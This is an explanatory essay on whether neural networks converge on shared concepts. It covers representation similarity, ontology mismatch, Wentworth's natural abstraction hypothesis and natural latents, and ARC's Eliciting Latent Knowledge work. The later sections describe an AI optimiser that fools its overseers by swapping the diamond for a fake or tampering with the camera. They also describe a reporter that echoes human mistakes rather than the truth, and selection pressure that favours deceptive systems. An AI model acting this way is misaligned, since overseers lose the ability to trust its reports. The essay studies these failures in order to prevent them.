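# Convergent representations across neural networks and what they imply about shared concepts between humans and AI

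## Shared concepts and the problem of ontology mismatch

Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from data by adjusting a very large number of numerical values. As a network processes an input, it produces internal patterns of activity called representations. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared the representations of separately trained networks and found them often similar, though far from identical, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Some of the similarity extends to networks trained on entirely different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, and some extends to human brains.

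These findings matter for AI safety because people state goals and questions in human concepts. If an advanced AI system represents the world using different concepts, an instruction about human health, for example, may not correspond to anything definite inside the system. This problem may be small if capable learners all arrive at much the same concepts. Researchers disagree about whether they will, and about how much a safety method should rely on the answer.

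### Representations and features

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is good. The numbers a layer produces for an input are that layer's representation of the input. This list, which has thousands of entries in large models, can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Similar inputs tend to have vectors that are close together. In a language model, the vector for "dog" is near those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

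A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, for example that a picture contains fur or that a sentence is in French. Many researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activity. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Elhage and colleagues popularised this idea in 2022. To read off a feature, one multiplies each number in h(x), the representation of input x, by the matching number in the direction φ and adds the products, which gives the score φᵀh(x).

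This picture has decent support. Simple linear readouts recover many concepts from many models, and pushing a model's activity along a single direction can change its behaviour in the expected way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats the picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, not a universal law. The review also uses "feature" broadly, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network, which leaves open whether the network itself divides the world up that way.

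### The same information in different coordinates

Comparing two networks takes more than comparing their vectors directly. Suppose a toy layer has two neurons and represents three inputs, a dog, a cat and a jellyfish. In network A, the next layer computes a "furry" score with the weights (1, 0), so the score is the first coordinate. Network B is A with all its vectors rotated by about 53 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), and its weights rotated the same way. Network C is A with the second coordinate tripled.

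| | Network A | Network B (rotated) | Network C (stretched) | Furry score in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Cat | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | (4, 9) | 4 |
| Jellyfish | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (0, 15) | 0 |
| Weights for the furry score | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | |

A and B give identical scores even though their vectors all differ. B represents fur along a different direction from A, so applying A's weights to B's vectors gives 3 for the dog, 0 for the cat and −4 for the jellyfish, which might lead someone to conclude that B has no concept of fur. The distances between the animals are also the same in A and B: about 3.2 from dog to cat, 4.5 from cat to jellyfish and 7.1 from dog to jellyfish.

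Network C is a harder case. Its furry scores match A's, and it has lost no information, because a later layer could undo the stretch by dividing its second weight by three. But the cat's nearest neighbour is now the jellyfish, at a distance of 7.2, while the dog is 9.1 away.

If a layer's representation h feeds into weights W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output Wh unchanged for any invertible matrix D. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the consequences on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After he inserted such a matrix and its inverse, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of representations (a measure of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. He also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. Of all the neighbours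 that appeared on either list, an average of 72 per cent appeared on both, and he found almost the same figure in a network that classifies photographs.

Researchers therefore compare networks indirectly, by feeding both the same inputs and checking whether the two clouds of vectors have the same shape. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". Under this comparison, A and B are identical and C scores lower. How closely real networks resemble A and B is an empirical question. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that distances stay consistent while coordinates differ. This is not guaranteed, and two networks could differ in ways that no rotation or stretch can undo.

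### A goal about diamonds

An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. Ontology mismatch occurs when an AI's concepts do not line up with the human concepts used to state its goals or people's questions to it. A and B have no serious mismatch, because a simple change of weights is enough to find the same concept in both. Mismatch is worrying when no adjustment of the weights picks out the concept.

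The article *ontology identification*, on the web forum LessWrong, uses the deliberately simple goal of making as much diamond as possible as an example. Diamond is precisely defined as carbon in which each atom has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their system stores each atom as an entry with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers write the goal as a count of type-6 entries whose list contains exactly four other type-6 entries.

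Then experiments reveal protons, neutrons and electrons, and the system adopts a better model of the world. That model has no type-6 entries, so the counting rule finds no diamonds. A person would easily conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, but the article offers no general formula that would make a machine do the same. Even this sensible repair requires a judgement. Carbon-14 behaves chemically like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and neither the original goal nor physics determines whether a diamond made of it counts.

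The article also considers a system that can entertain only universes made of classical atoms. Given evidence for quantum physics, it would settle on the simplest explanation that uses only such atoms, which is that a giant computer is simulating quantum physics and controlling the system's camera feed. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer. We cannot predict what it would do in our universe.

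An even stranger system would model the world with an arbitrary program that happens to predict its camera feed well. That program may contain full information about diamonds, but programmers have no general rule for finding it. Defining the goal by what the camera shows does not help either, since the system could then succeed by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

This setup is unrealistic, as the article acknowledges. A practical system would use a map with several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would rarely track single atoms. The article claims that trouble would start well before the system discovered any new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Trained networks pose a harder problem than the imaginary system because nobody wrote their type-6 entries, so engineers must find the concept before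 they can deal with changes in how it is represented.

De Blanc (2011) gave an earlier and more formal account of the idea in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considered an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state in the agent's ontology. If the agent replaces its ontology, the function may no longer apply to anything, which De Blanc called an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature might understand temperature as the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

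De Blanc proposed translating the new ontology into the old one. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on O₀. If a map φ assigns to each state in O₁ a state in O₀, or a probability distribution over such states, then the composite U∘φ scores states in O₁. He chose φ, together with a map from O₀ to O₁, so that each model could simulate the other as accurately as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent would observe.

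He tried this with an agent that believes a corridor has four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The computed map sent each end of the new corridor to the corresponding end of the old one and split the middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal gave utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, which is what most people would want.

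The example is tiny, and De Blanc called his method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method also works here because a five-cell corridor has nearly the same structure as a four-cell one. De Blanc expected such similarity, since two models of the same reality should each resemble that reality and therefore each other. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers who later proposed that AI models are converging, told Quanta Magazine much the same about language and vision models, calling them "shadows of the same world". The evidence on convergence might help settle whether a new ontology will usually be a near copy of the old one, as in the corridor, or something like the arbitrary program.

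### Two standards for a safety method

How reassuring such evidence is depends on the standard a safety method must meet. The typical-case standard requires a method to work for the systems that training is likely to produce, while the worst-case standard requires it to work for every system that training could plausibly produce.

A lift needs both kinds of engineering. The engineer who chooses the cable thickness works from what people weigh and how many fit in the car, then adds a generous margin. The emergency brake exists for the rare case when a cable fails, so its designer can't rely on cables seldom snapping. The brake has to hold the car however the cable failed.

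The 2021 essay *My research methodology* clearly states the worst-case standard for AI. It says that most techniques for preventing serious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalise. The essay seeks training methods that work however those facts turn out, so it rejects any method for which someone can tell a plausible story of disaster. It guesses that the chance of finding a method that passes is 25 to 50 per cent.

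The word "plausible" means this demand doesn't cover every conceivable machine. One of the essay's failure stories involves an AI that models the world purely in atoms. This is impossible, since no computer can run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes the computer. The author then repairs the story by imagining a model that is alien but simpler than atomic physics, and judges that this could really happen. So under the worst-case standard, facts about the world count only if they rule a story out, not if they merely make it unlikely.

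Under the typical-case standard, only the likelihood of a mismatch matters, and there is a decent argument for this standard. Ordinary training does not select for systems with untranslatable concepts, so if such systems are rare, developers will probably never build one. The argument is weaker when some process does search for mismatches, as when a capable planner tries thousands of actions and keeps whichever scores best by an imperfect measure.

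### The argument from convergence

The case for relaxing the worst-case demand can now be put in steps.

1. Separately trained networks converge with one another, and more so as they become more capable.
2. Networks also converge with humans, in their internal activity and in the concepts they use.
3. Human concepts will therefore be present in advanced AI systems.
4. Safety methods therefore need not handle alien concepts, and can assume that the concepts people care about are there to be found.

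The best-known form of the first step is the conjecture in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Isola and two colleagues, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Others dispute the measurements. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a re-analysis in which a team there asked what the similarity scores meant. For the second step, researchers turn to brain scans. In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 630 models with the brain activity of four people looking at photographs.

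The third step goes beyond any such measurement because it extrapolates from present systems to more capable ones, and from average similarity to the presence of particular concepts. Two systems can score high on similarity over thousands of everyday photographs and still differ on the one concept that a goal depends on. Even when a network has the concept, someone still has to find it, as with the furry direction in network B. The last step is a judgement about risk, and one could accept the first three and still reject this one.

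There are three main views of this argument. The optimistic view rests on John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. The critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes this hypothesis as the claim that the world contains low-dimensional summaries useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of learners will converge on them. The worst-case view holds that safety methods must work even if an AI's ontology is alien, whatever today's networks look like. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) therefore looked for ways to train an AI to report what it knows "even in the worst case". The third view is the *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, which Jan Kulveit set out in May 2026. It holds that convergence is real but depends on shared data, shared pressures and similar architectures, and may break down when these change.

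Optimists and Kulveit can accept nearly every similarity score published so far and still disagree about what causes the similarity. If the structure of the world causes it, it should persist in systems that learn by very different means. It may not persist if the cause is shared training conditions, such as the overlapping collections of human text and images that many current models learn from. The two sides can also disagree about whether the similarity extends to individual features and the computations that connect them, and whether it extends to human concepts or is only a rough likeness of geometry.

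Researchers who focus on the worst case worry about what happens away from ordinary inputs. Two concepts of "diamond" may agree on every stone in a jeweller's window but disagree about what a powerful system finds when it searches for the easiest arrangement of matter that satisfies one of them. Kulveit shares this worry. An optimist has to show either that the concepts would still agree under such a search or that a safety method can work without that agreement.

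## The optimistic view that capable learners find the same abstractions

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He argues that the exact position of almost any molecule in a forest makes no difference to anything far away, because the jostling of the air in between wipes out its influence. A system that has to predict how the forest affects distant things can therefore keep a short summary of where the trees stand, how tall they are, and perhaps their species, and drop the rest. Wentworth thinks "tree" and most other ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind. He expects very different learners to arrive at them because other ways of predicting the world well are far less efficient.

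### What the hypothesis claims

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) announced a project to check this idea, which he thought would dramatically simplify alignment if true. He split the hypothesis into three claims, each of which could be false on its own.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. To predict a sled's speed, a physicist needs only a handful of variables. In his short outline *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that something like this must hold fairly often for science to work as it does. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately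 the same summaries.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, argue that people converge on the same abstractions because small children can learn a new word from a few examples. A few examples carry very little information, so a child must have done nearly all the narrowing of possible meanings before hearing the word. The paper cites the measured similarity between networks as evidence that machines converge too.

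Even if the world can be summarized well, different learners could settle on different summaries. For a spinning gear with rotational speed ω and temperature T, one learner might track ω and T while another tracks ω²T or some other blend of the form ωᵅTᵝ. Each blend discards the motion of individual atoms and keeps information that matters at a distance. If learners were scattered across this continuum, few of their abstractions would match. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore also claims that natural abstractions are discrete, and that they include speed and temperature but not the blends.

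A learner need not have every abstraction on the list. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but learns it quickly after seeing some. Wentworth similarly expects AI systems to have some concepts that people lack but could learn. He makes an exception for systems with so much hardware that they can use abstractions too large to fit in a human brain. This exception is a problem for a safety argument, because people most need to understand very powerful systems.

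### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to define exactly which summaries count as natural. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container, each described molecule by molecule. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions.

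- Mediation: once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that learning more about one gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: R can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. The gas's temperature comes very close. Either chunk is enough to estimate it precisely, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in the other.

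A mediator must contain all the information the parts share, and a redundant variable can contain only information they share, so many variables satisfy just one condition. Whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C can be read from either chunk, but it does not mediate, because the chunks also share more precise information about their temperature. Temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll does mediate, but it is not redundant, because the die roll cannot be read from the gas.

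According to the central theorem, if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant across them, then M determines R. In the exact case, redundancy means that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value m of M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given m too. Suppose R takes some value r with probability p, given m. The chance that both functions equal r is p, because they always agree, and it is also p², because they are independent. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1, which means that R has only one possible value once M is known.

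The same argument fits in one line of information theory. Let H(R|M) be the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains when M is known, and let I(X₁;X₂|M) be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share when M is known. Then

H(R|M) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0.

The inequality holds because applying a function to a variable cannot create shared information, and the final zero is the mediation condition.

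Suppose that N is a natural latent. Since N is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. Since N also mediates, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. If two learners each have a natural latent over the same two parts, each latent determines the other. The two latents therefore hold the same information, though the learners may label it differently, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

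### A coin tossed 1,000 times

Exact natural latents are rare, so the practical value of the theorem depends on what happens when its conditions hold only roughly. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 tosses and X₂ the last 500. Given the bias, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the bias mediates exactly between them. Each half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.02. If the first half contains 309 heads and the second 294, the estimates are 0.618 and 0.588, so two people who each saw only one half would describe the coin in nearly the same way. The bias, known to within about 0.02, is an approximate natural latent.

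The rough estimate works here, but the exact number of heads would not. Suppose someone knows that exactly 603 of the 1,000 tosses were heads. On seeing 309 heads in the first half, that person can deduce that the second half had 294, so the last digits of the count make the halves dependent. According to *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier web post that makes this point with a die, the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from such low-order detail. The parts must also be large enough. With only two tosses, one in each part, no good natural latent exists, because a single toss reveals very little about the bias.

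For the approximate theorem, let ε_med be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given M, and suppose that either part alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. The result is

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

This holds because H(R|M) is the sum of what X₁ reveals about R given M and the uncertainty about R that remains after that. The remaining uncertainty is at most ε_red. Given M, X₁ reveals no more about R than it does about R and X₂ together. That joint information is what X₁ reveals about X₂, which is ε_med, plus what X₁ adds about R once X₂ is known, which is again at most ε_red.

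Wentworth and Lorell worked out the numbers for two batches of 1,000 tosses each, treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Their R is the median of the first batch, or whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that the two batches could easily disagree. Mediation is exact, so by the theorem the true bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so it is much tighter for two large batches than for 2,000 separate tosses.

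### Translation between two agents

The 2025 paper turns the theorem into a statement about translating concepts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂, meaning it accounts for everything that links them. The question is when Alice, who knows nothing else about how Bob thinks, can be certain that her concept is a function of his.

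Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain Bob's latent determines her concept exactly when her concept is a natural latent. If it is, the theorem gives the guarantee, since Bob's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines hers. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, which is a mediator because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's concept must then be a function of X₁. Bob might equally have used X₂, so her concept must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition. Both directions still hold under small errors in mediation and redundancy.

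Their earlier work used a looser condition, in which the two parts had to give the same information about a latent but neither had to determine its value. Two such latents would agree about the observations, but each could contain unrelated random noise, so neither fully determined the other. In the post announcing the 2025 paper, they report a proof that a latent of the stricter kind exists whenever one of the looser kind does.

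The result bears on ontology mismatch and, unlike De Blanc's translation method, does not need the new ontology to resemble the old one. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are linked, then any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the new theory's variables. The paper suggests that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts will carry over to the next theory.

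The assumptions are still demanding. The agents must agree about what they expect to observe, at least for these two parts, but a very capable AI would presumably predict many things better than people do. The agents must also agree on how to divide the observations into parts.

Because Bob is free to use X₁, we can infer little about his mind from the guarantee. If X₁ is a list of every molecule in a chunk of gas, temperature is a function of it, but Bob may never have calculated temperature or had any use for it. The programmers searching an arbitrary program for diamonds faced much the same problem. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive arguments, not yet backed by a theorem, for expecting learners to represent natural latents explicitly. A predictor with limited capacity somewhere between its inputs and outputs should tend to pass along the smallest mediator, and a system that must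 cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track whatever is redundant.

### Gaps in the formal programme

Critics have focused on the gap between these theorems and the hypothesis they are meant to support. The most serious objection is that the theorems measure information without accounting for the computation needed to use it. Some scrambling rules are easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled this way still determines the original in the theorem's sense, but no one can read it. An AI could contain a human concept in a similarly unreadable form. In the rotated network, a simple change of weights was enough to find the furry direction, but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the recovery can be. Wentworth agreed with this objection in 2023 and said he had turned to how abstractions are encoded. The 2025 theorems are still only about information.

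A further difficulty is that the answer depends on how one divides the world. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If we describe the system by the two positions, the information about the side is redundant, because either position is enough to determine it. But a physicist could describe it just as completely by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. Then only the centre of mass determines the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

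Wentworth replies that physical influence travels locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide things up, into patches of space and time. The critics were tentatively sceptical, since centre-of-mass descriptions mix separate places and physicists find them perfectly reasonable. The 2025 paper sets the dispute aside by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the parts. Patches of space also seem a poor fit for some familiar concepts. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor, no one can tell from any one of them that there are three things. One could perhaps recover "three" as what many different trios have in common, but the theory was built around physical objects, and it is unclear how far it extends to mathematical ideas.

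Some of the older objections are now weaker. Wentworth's early theorems concerned information that survives over infinite distances, but most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances. A gear's rotation, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. Natural latents improve on this because they work for two finite parts, with explicit error bounds. However, the theory still does not explain whether the world has distinct levels of abstraction or a continuum.

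There is also no theorem for abstractability itself. Wentworth once described the claim that distant summaries have few dimensions as more or less proven, but later accepted that he had been overexcited. The existing theorems compare two finished models, so they don't show which variables a learner with limited data and computing power would find. Experiments could help show this, but two years after Wentworth announced his project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major ones. He answered that he had run simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that for the details he was still working out, it is hard to know what an experiment measures. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the programme has between one and ten full-time researchers. It lists condensation, a separate theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat,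 among the programme's recent products.

The theorems are therefore best read as describing what it would mean for a concept to be natural. They give little reason to believe that "tree" or "person" is a natural concept. The case that they are rests on everyday examples and on what researchers find inside networks.

### What would count against convergence

*Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the hypothesis in another way, using a small game. An agent sees a grid of 36 black and white pixels and can move a cursor around it, flipping any pixel it lands on. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. If nothing limits the length of its program, training might produce 36 separate rules, one for each pixel. If training penalises long programs, the agent will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An equally constrained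 agent whose goal is a white rim around a black central square will probably learn "rim" and "centre" instead. The two agents would then have different concepts, even though they live in the same world and see it in the same way.

The essay concludes that learners converge when they have similar senses, environments, pressures and goals, and that these similarities explain nearly all of the convergence. For almost any concept, one could design a learner that lacks it. A learner with a black-and-white camera, for example, would never form the concept of blue. A hypothesis that made exceptions for all such learners would amount to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

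In a reply to the essay, Wentworth accepted only one of the four conditions, that the environments must be mostly the same. Different senses, he argued, only raise the level of capability at which convergence happens. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He denied that pressures or goals must be similar, and said that a failure to converge under different pressures or goals is one of the standard findings that would falsify the hypothesis. He did require that the pressures and goals reward fairly general abilities, and that the systems actually acquire those abilities.

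His underlying argument is that a system has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and with little computation. It could in principle avoid them by simulating the world particle by particle, which would take a lot of computation, or by using concepts that don't fit the world, which would lead to bad predictions.

The pixel game falls outside the proviso because it rewards one narrow skill. It also contains very little to discover, since the grid starts in a random configuration. If the pixels are set independently, no region gives information about another, and the only natural latents are trivial. The concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule. A commenter on the essay suggested putting both agents on one board, where each would have to predict the other's moves. The first agent would then have a reason to learn "rim", because the rim would be part of the world it has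 to model.

The capability proviso makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If two networks have different concepts, a defender can reply that they were not capable enough, and there is no agreed measure of the threshold. The claim that abstractions are discrete is easier to test, because Wentworth applies it to weaker systems too. If he is right, limited learners should hold different selections from the same list, so finding many that use arbitrary blends like ω²T would count against the hypothesis now. Among more capable systems, it would be damaging to find two that had learned about the same environment under different goals and ended up with concepts that do not translate. Agreement among present networks is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since shared training data could also explain it.

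### Alignment by default

Wentworth drew out the safety implications in a 2020 essay, *Alignment By Default*. He begins by imagining a perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of some humans. It would predict everything they do, so in a sense it contains their values. But nobody could use it to give an AI a goal without first working out which patterns of molecules amount to a value. Wentworth calls this the problem of pointing, and regards it as harder than getting the information into the model.

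Neural networks seem to do better than the simulation. Networks trained only to predict their data often represent "tree" simply, as the activity of one neuron or along one direction. Wentworth argues that this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction and a network with limited capacity has to use such abstractions. If human values are also natural abstractions, a network trained for prediction should represent them simply too, which would make pointing to them much easier.

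This last step combines two separate claims. The first is that the things people care about, such as other people, health and forests, are natural abstractions. Wentworth calls these things the inputs to human values. The second is that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. In 2020 he argued for the second claim by analogy, suggesting that values are part of the information in the concept of a human, roughly as branching patterns are part of the information in the concept of a tree. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

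He later said that figure covered the hypothesis and the claim about inputs together, and raised it to at least 85 per cent. He gave no number for the claim that values themselves are natural, which he called more uncertain, and he said the main argument against it is how widely values differ between distant cultures. Although the 2020 essay refers to the values themselves, its 70 per cent should not be read as his current estimate for that stronger claim. If only the inputs are natural, an AI might understand well what a person is and what pain is, but people would still have to specify what they want done about them.

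Even if an AI has a simple representation of human values, developers still have to get it to act on that representation. Wentworth imagines training in two stages. A network first learns to predict a large body of data, forming its concepts along the way, and developers then train it on feedback about what humans want. This feedback reflects human values imperfectly because people make mistakes and can be fooled, so a system that learned to satisfy it exactly would learn to exploit the mistakes. But if the feedback is noisy enough, the easiest way for the system to score well may be to use the model of human values it already has as a proxy for the feedback.

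The feedback has to be good enough to pick out human values but not so good that it reveals how the developers collected it. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and expects most training objectives not to meet them. Developers might still succeed by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to behave well. But selecting systems for seeming to behave well also favours those that deceive. Wentworth considers this the main way the plan would fail, and it can happen without the AI deliberately plotting.

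He put the chance that this second stage works at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming the first has succeeded. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance for the first stage gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, a later essay by another writer, raises the figure to around 30 per cent because of advances in AI since then. Developers now build chat models in much this way, training them first on prediction and then on feedback, but that alone doesn't show whether the models act on a concept of human values or of what earns approval.

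An alternative is to look for the representation of human values directly and connect it to the system's goals, without relying on feedback to find it. Wentworth thought this plausible, but saw that researchers might fail to recognise the representation even if they found it, because they do not know what kind of object they are looking for. Much of his work on natural latents is an attempt to determine what kind of object it is.

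Wentworth's optimism was limited. He thought machines would probably share human concepts, but that this was unlikely to be enough by itself to align them. For the long term he halved his overall estimate of success, to about 5 per cent, because the method would become unreliable as systems grew more powerful. People would have to use the first aligned system to help align its successors. He considered this close to the best possible position if that system really was pursuing human values, since it would have no deceptive tendencies to pass on, but he knew of no sure way to tell whether it was.

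## The view that safety methods must survive an alien ontology

An AI could share every human concept, and people might still not know what it had worked out. Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem in a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. They used the term "latent knowledge" for information that a system relies on to make predictions but does not show in its output.

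### The diamond in the vault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs it while the owner watches through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show next. The owner, or a model that imitates the owner's judgement, rates that video. A search program tests many sequences in this way and carries out the one with the best rating.

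A sequence of actions gets a good rating if it stops a thief, but also if it swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or makes the camera show a false picture. If the search covers enough sequences, it may find one of these even if nothing in the system intends to deceive. More cameras would help for a while, but the search would then favour sequences that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on an arms race between people and their own AI.

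To predict what the camera will show after a swap, the predictor must represent the swap in some form. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposed adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject any plan that got the answer "no", without understanding how the plan worked.

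The obvious way to train a reporter is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that people watching the video can tell what happened, and to reward the reporter for matching their answers. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this as plausible because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and translating its conclusions into human terms may be the most natural way to answer.

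### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues explored how this could fail by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables with links showing which ones affect which. Once some are observed, it gives probabilities for the rest. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is what is at that point.

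When asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and checks which human value that location falls under. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| Situation | Among the training cases? | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
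| The vault stops a robber at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The third situation cannot help in training because people would mislabel it. In the other two, the reporters give the same answers and get the same score, so training produces whichever is easier to find. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator. The owner would then be relying on a reporter that fails to flag any trick good enough to fool the owner.

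De Blanc's method for translating between ontologies has a similar weakness, as the paper notes in a footnote. Suppose the vault is in state X, where the camera has been tampered with, but to a person it looks like state Y, where nothing is wrong. Mapping X to Y lets the old model imitate the new one perfectly, because someone who believes Y expects to see exactly what the camera shows. The translated goal would then count the diamond as safe.

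### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues arrived at this failure through a game on paper. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a scenario in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and what bad reporter the method would produce. The breaker does not have to show that the scenario is likely. The builder can reply that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would produce the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new method.

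The breaker must describe a clear failure, in which the system understands the question, has the information and still gives a plainly wrong answer. A quick swap for a fake qualifies. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years does not qualify, since people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond was gone. This restriction postpones the borderline cases, like the carbon-14 diamond, that make ontology identification philosophically awkward.

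The next three rounds of the game were attempts to find training data on which the two reporters would differ. In the first, a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people and then supplies the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only a few others concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer would then be penalized in training. But the breaker can propose a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred. That reporter would pass every test of this kind and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

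The builder's second idea is to have AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that this may take far more computing power than training the predictor. A network might learn to predict how proteins fold long before anyone could afford to train one that explains why. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the cost of ordinary training, because developers would otherwise have a strong incentive to skip it.

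In the third round, a program searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would most improve its predictions, and people adopt the result instead of trying to discover a better model themselves. The breaker responds that the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", a problem called ontology mismatch. People would then have an excellent predictor of the video but no way to tell from it whether the diamond was safe.

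*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares finding familiar concepts in an AI's model of the world to receiving code from aliens that simulates our universe. By watching the simulation run, people might find the parts that correspond to familiar objects, and the match might then seem obviously right. Rather than rely on that hope, the report aims to describe how people would recognise the correct match for any model proposed by the "breaker", whose role is to find counterexamples.

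### When translation becomes too long

Since no set of examples seemed sufficient, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training prefer the direct translator even when both reporters score equally. One way is to penalise long programs. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept.

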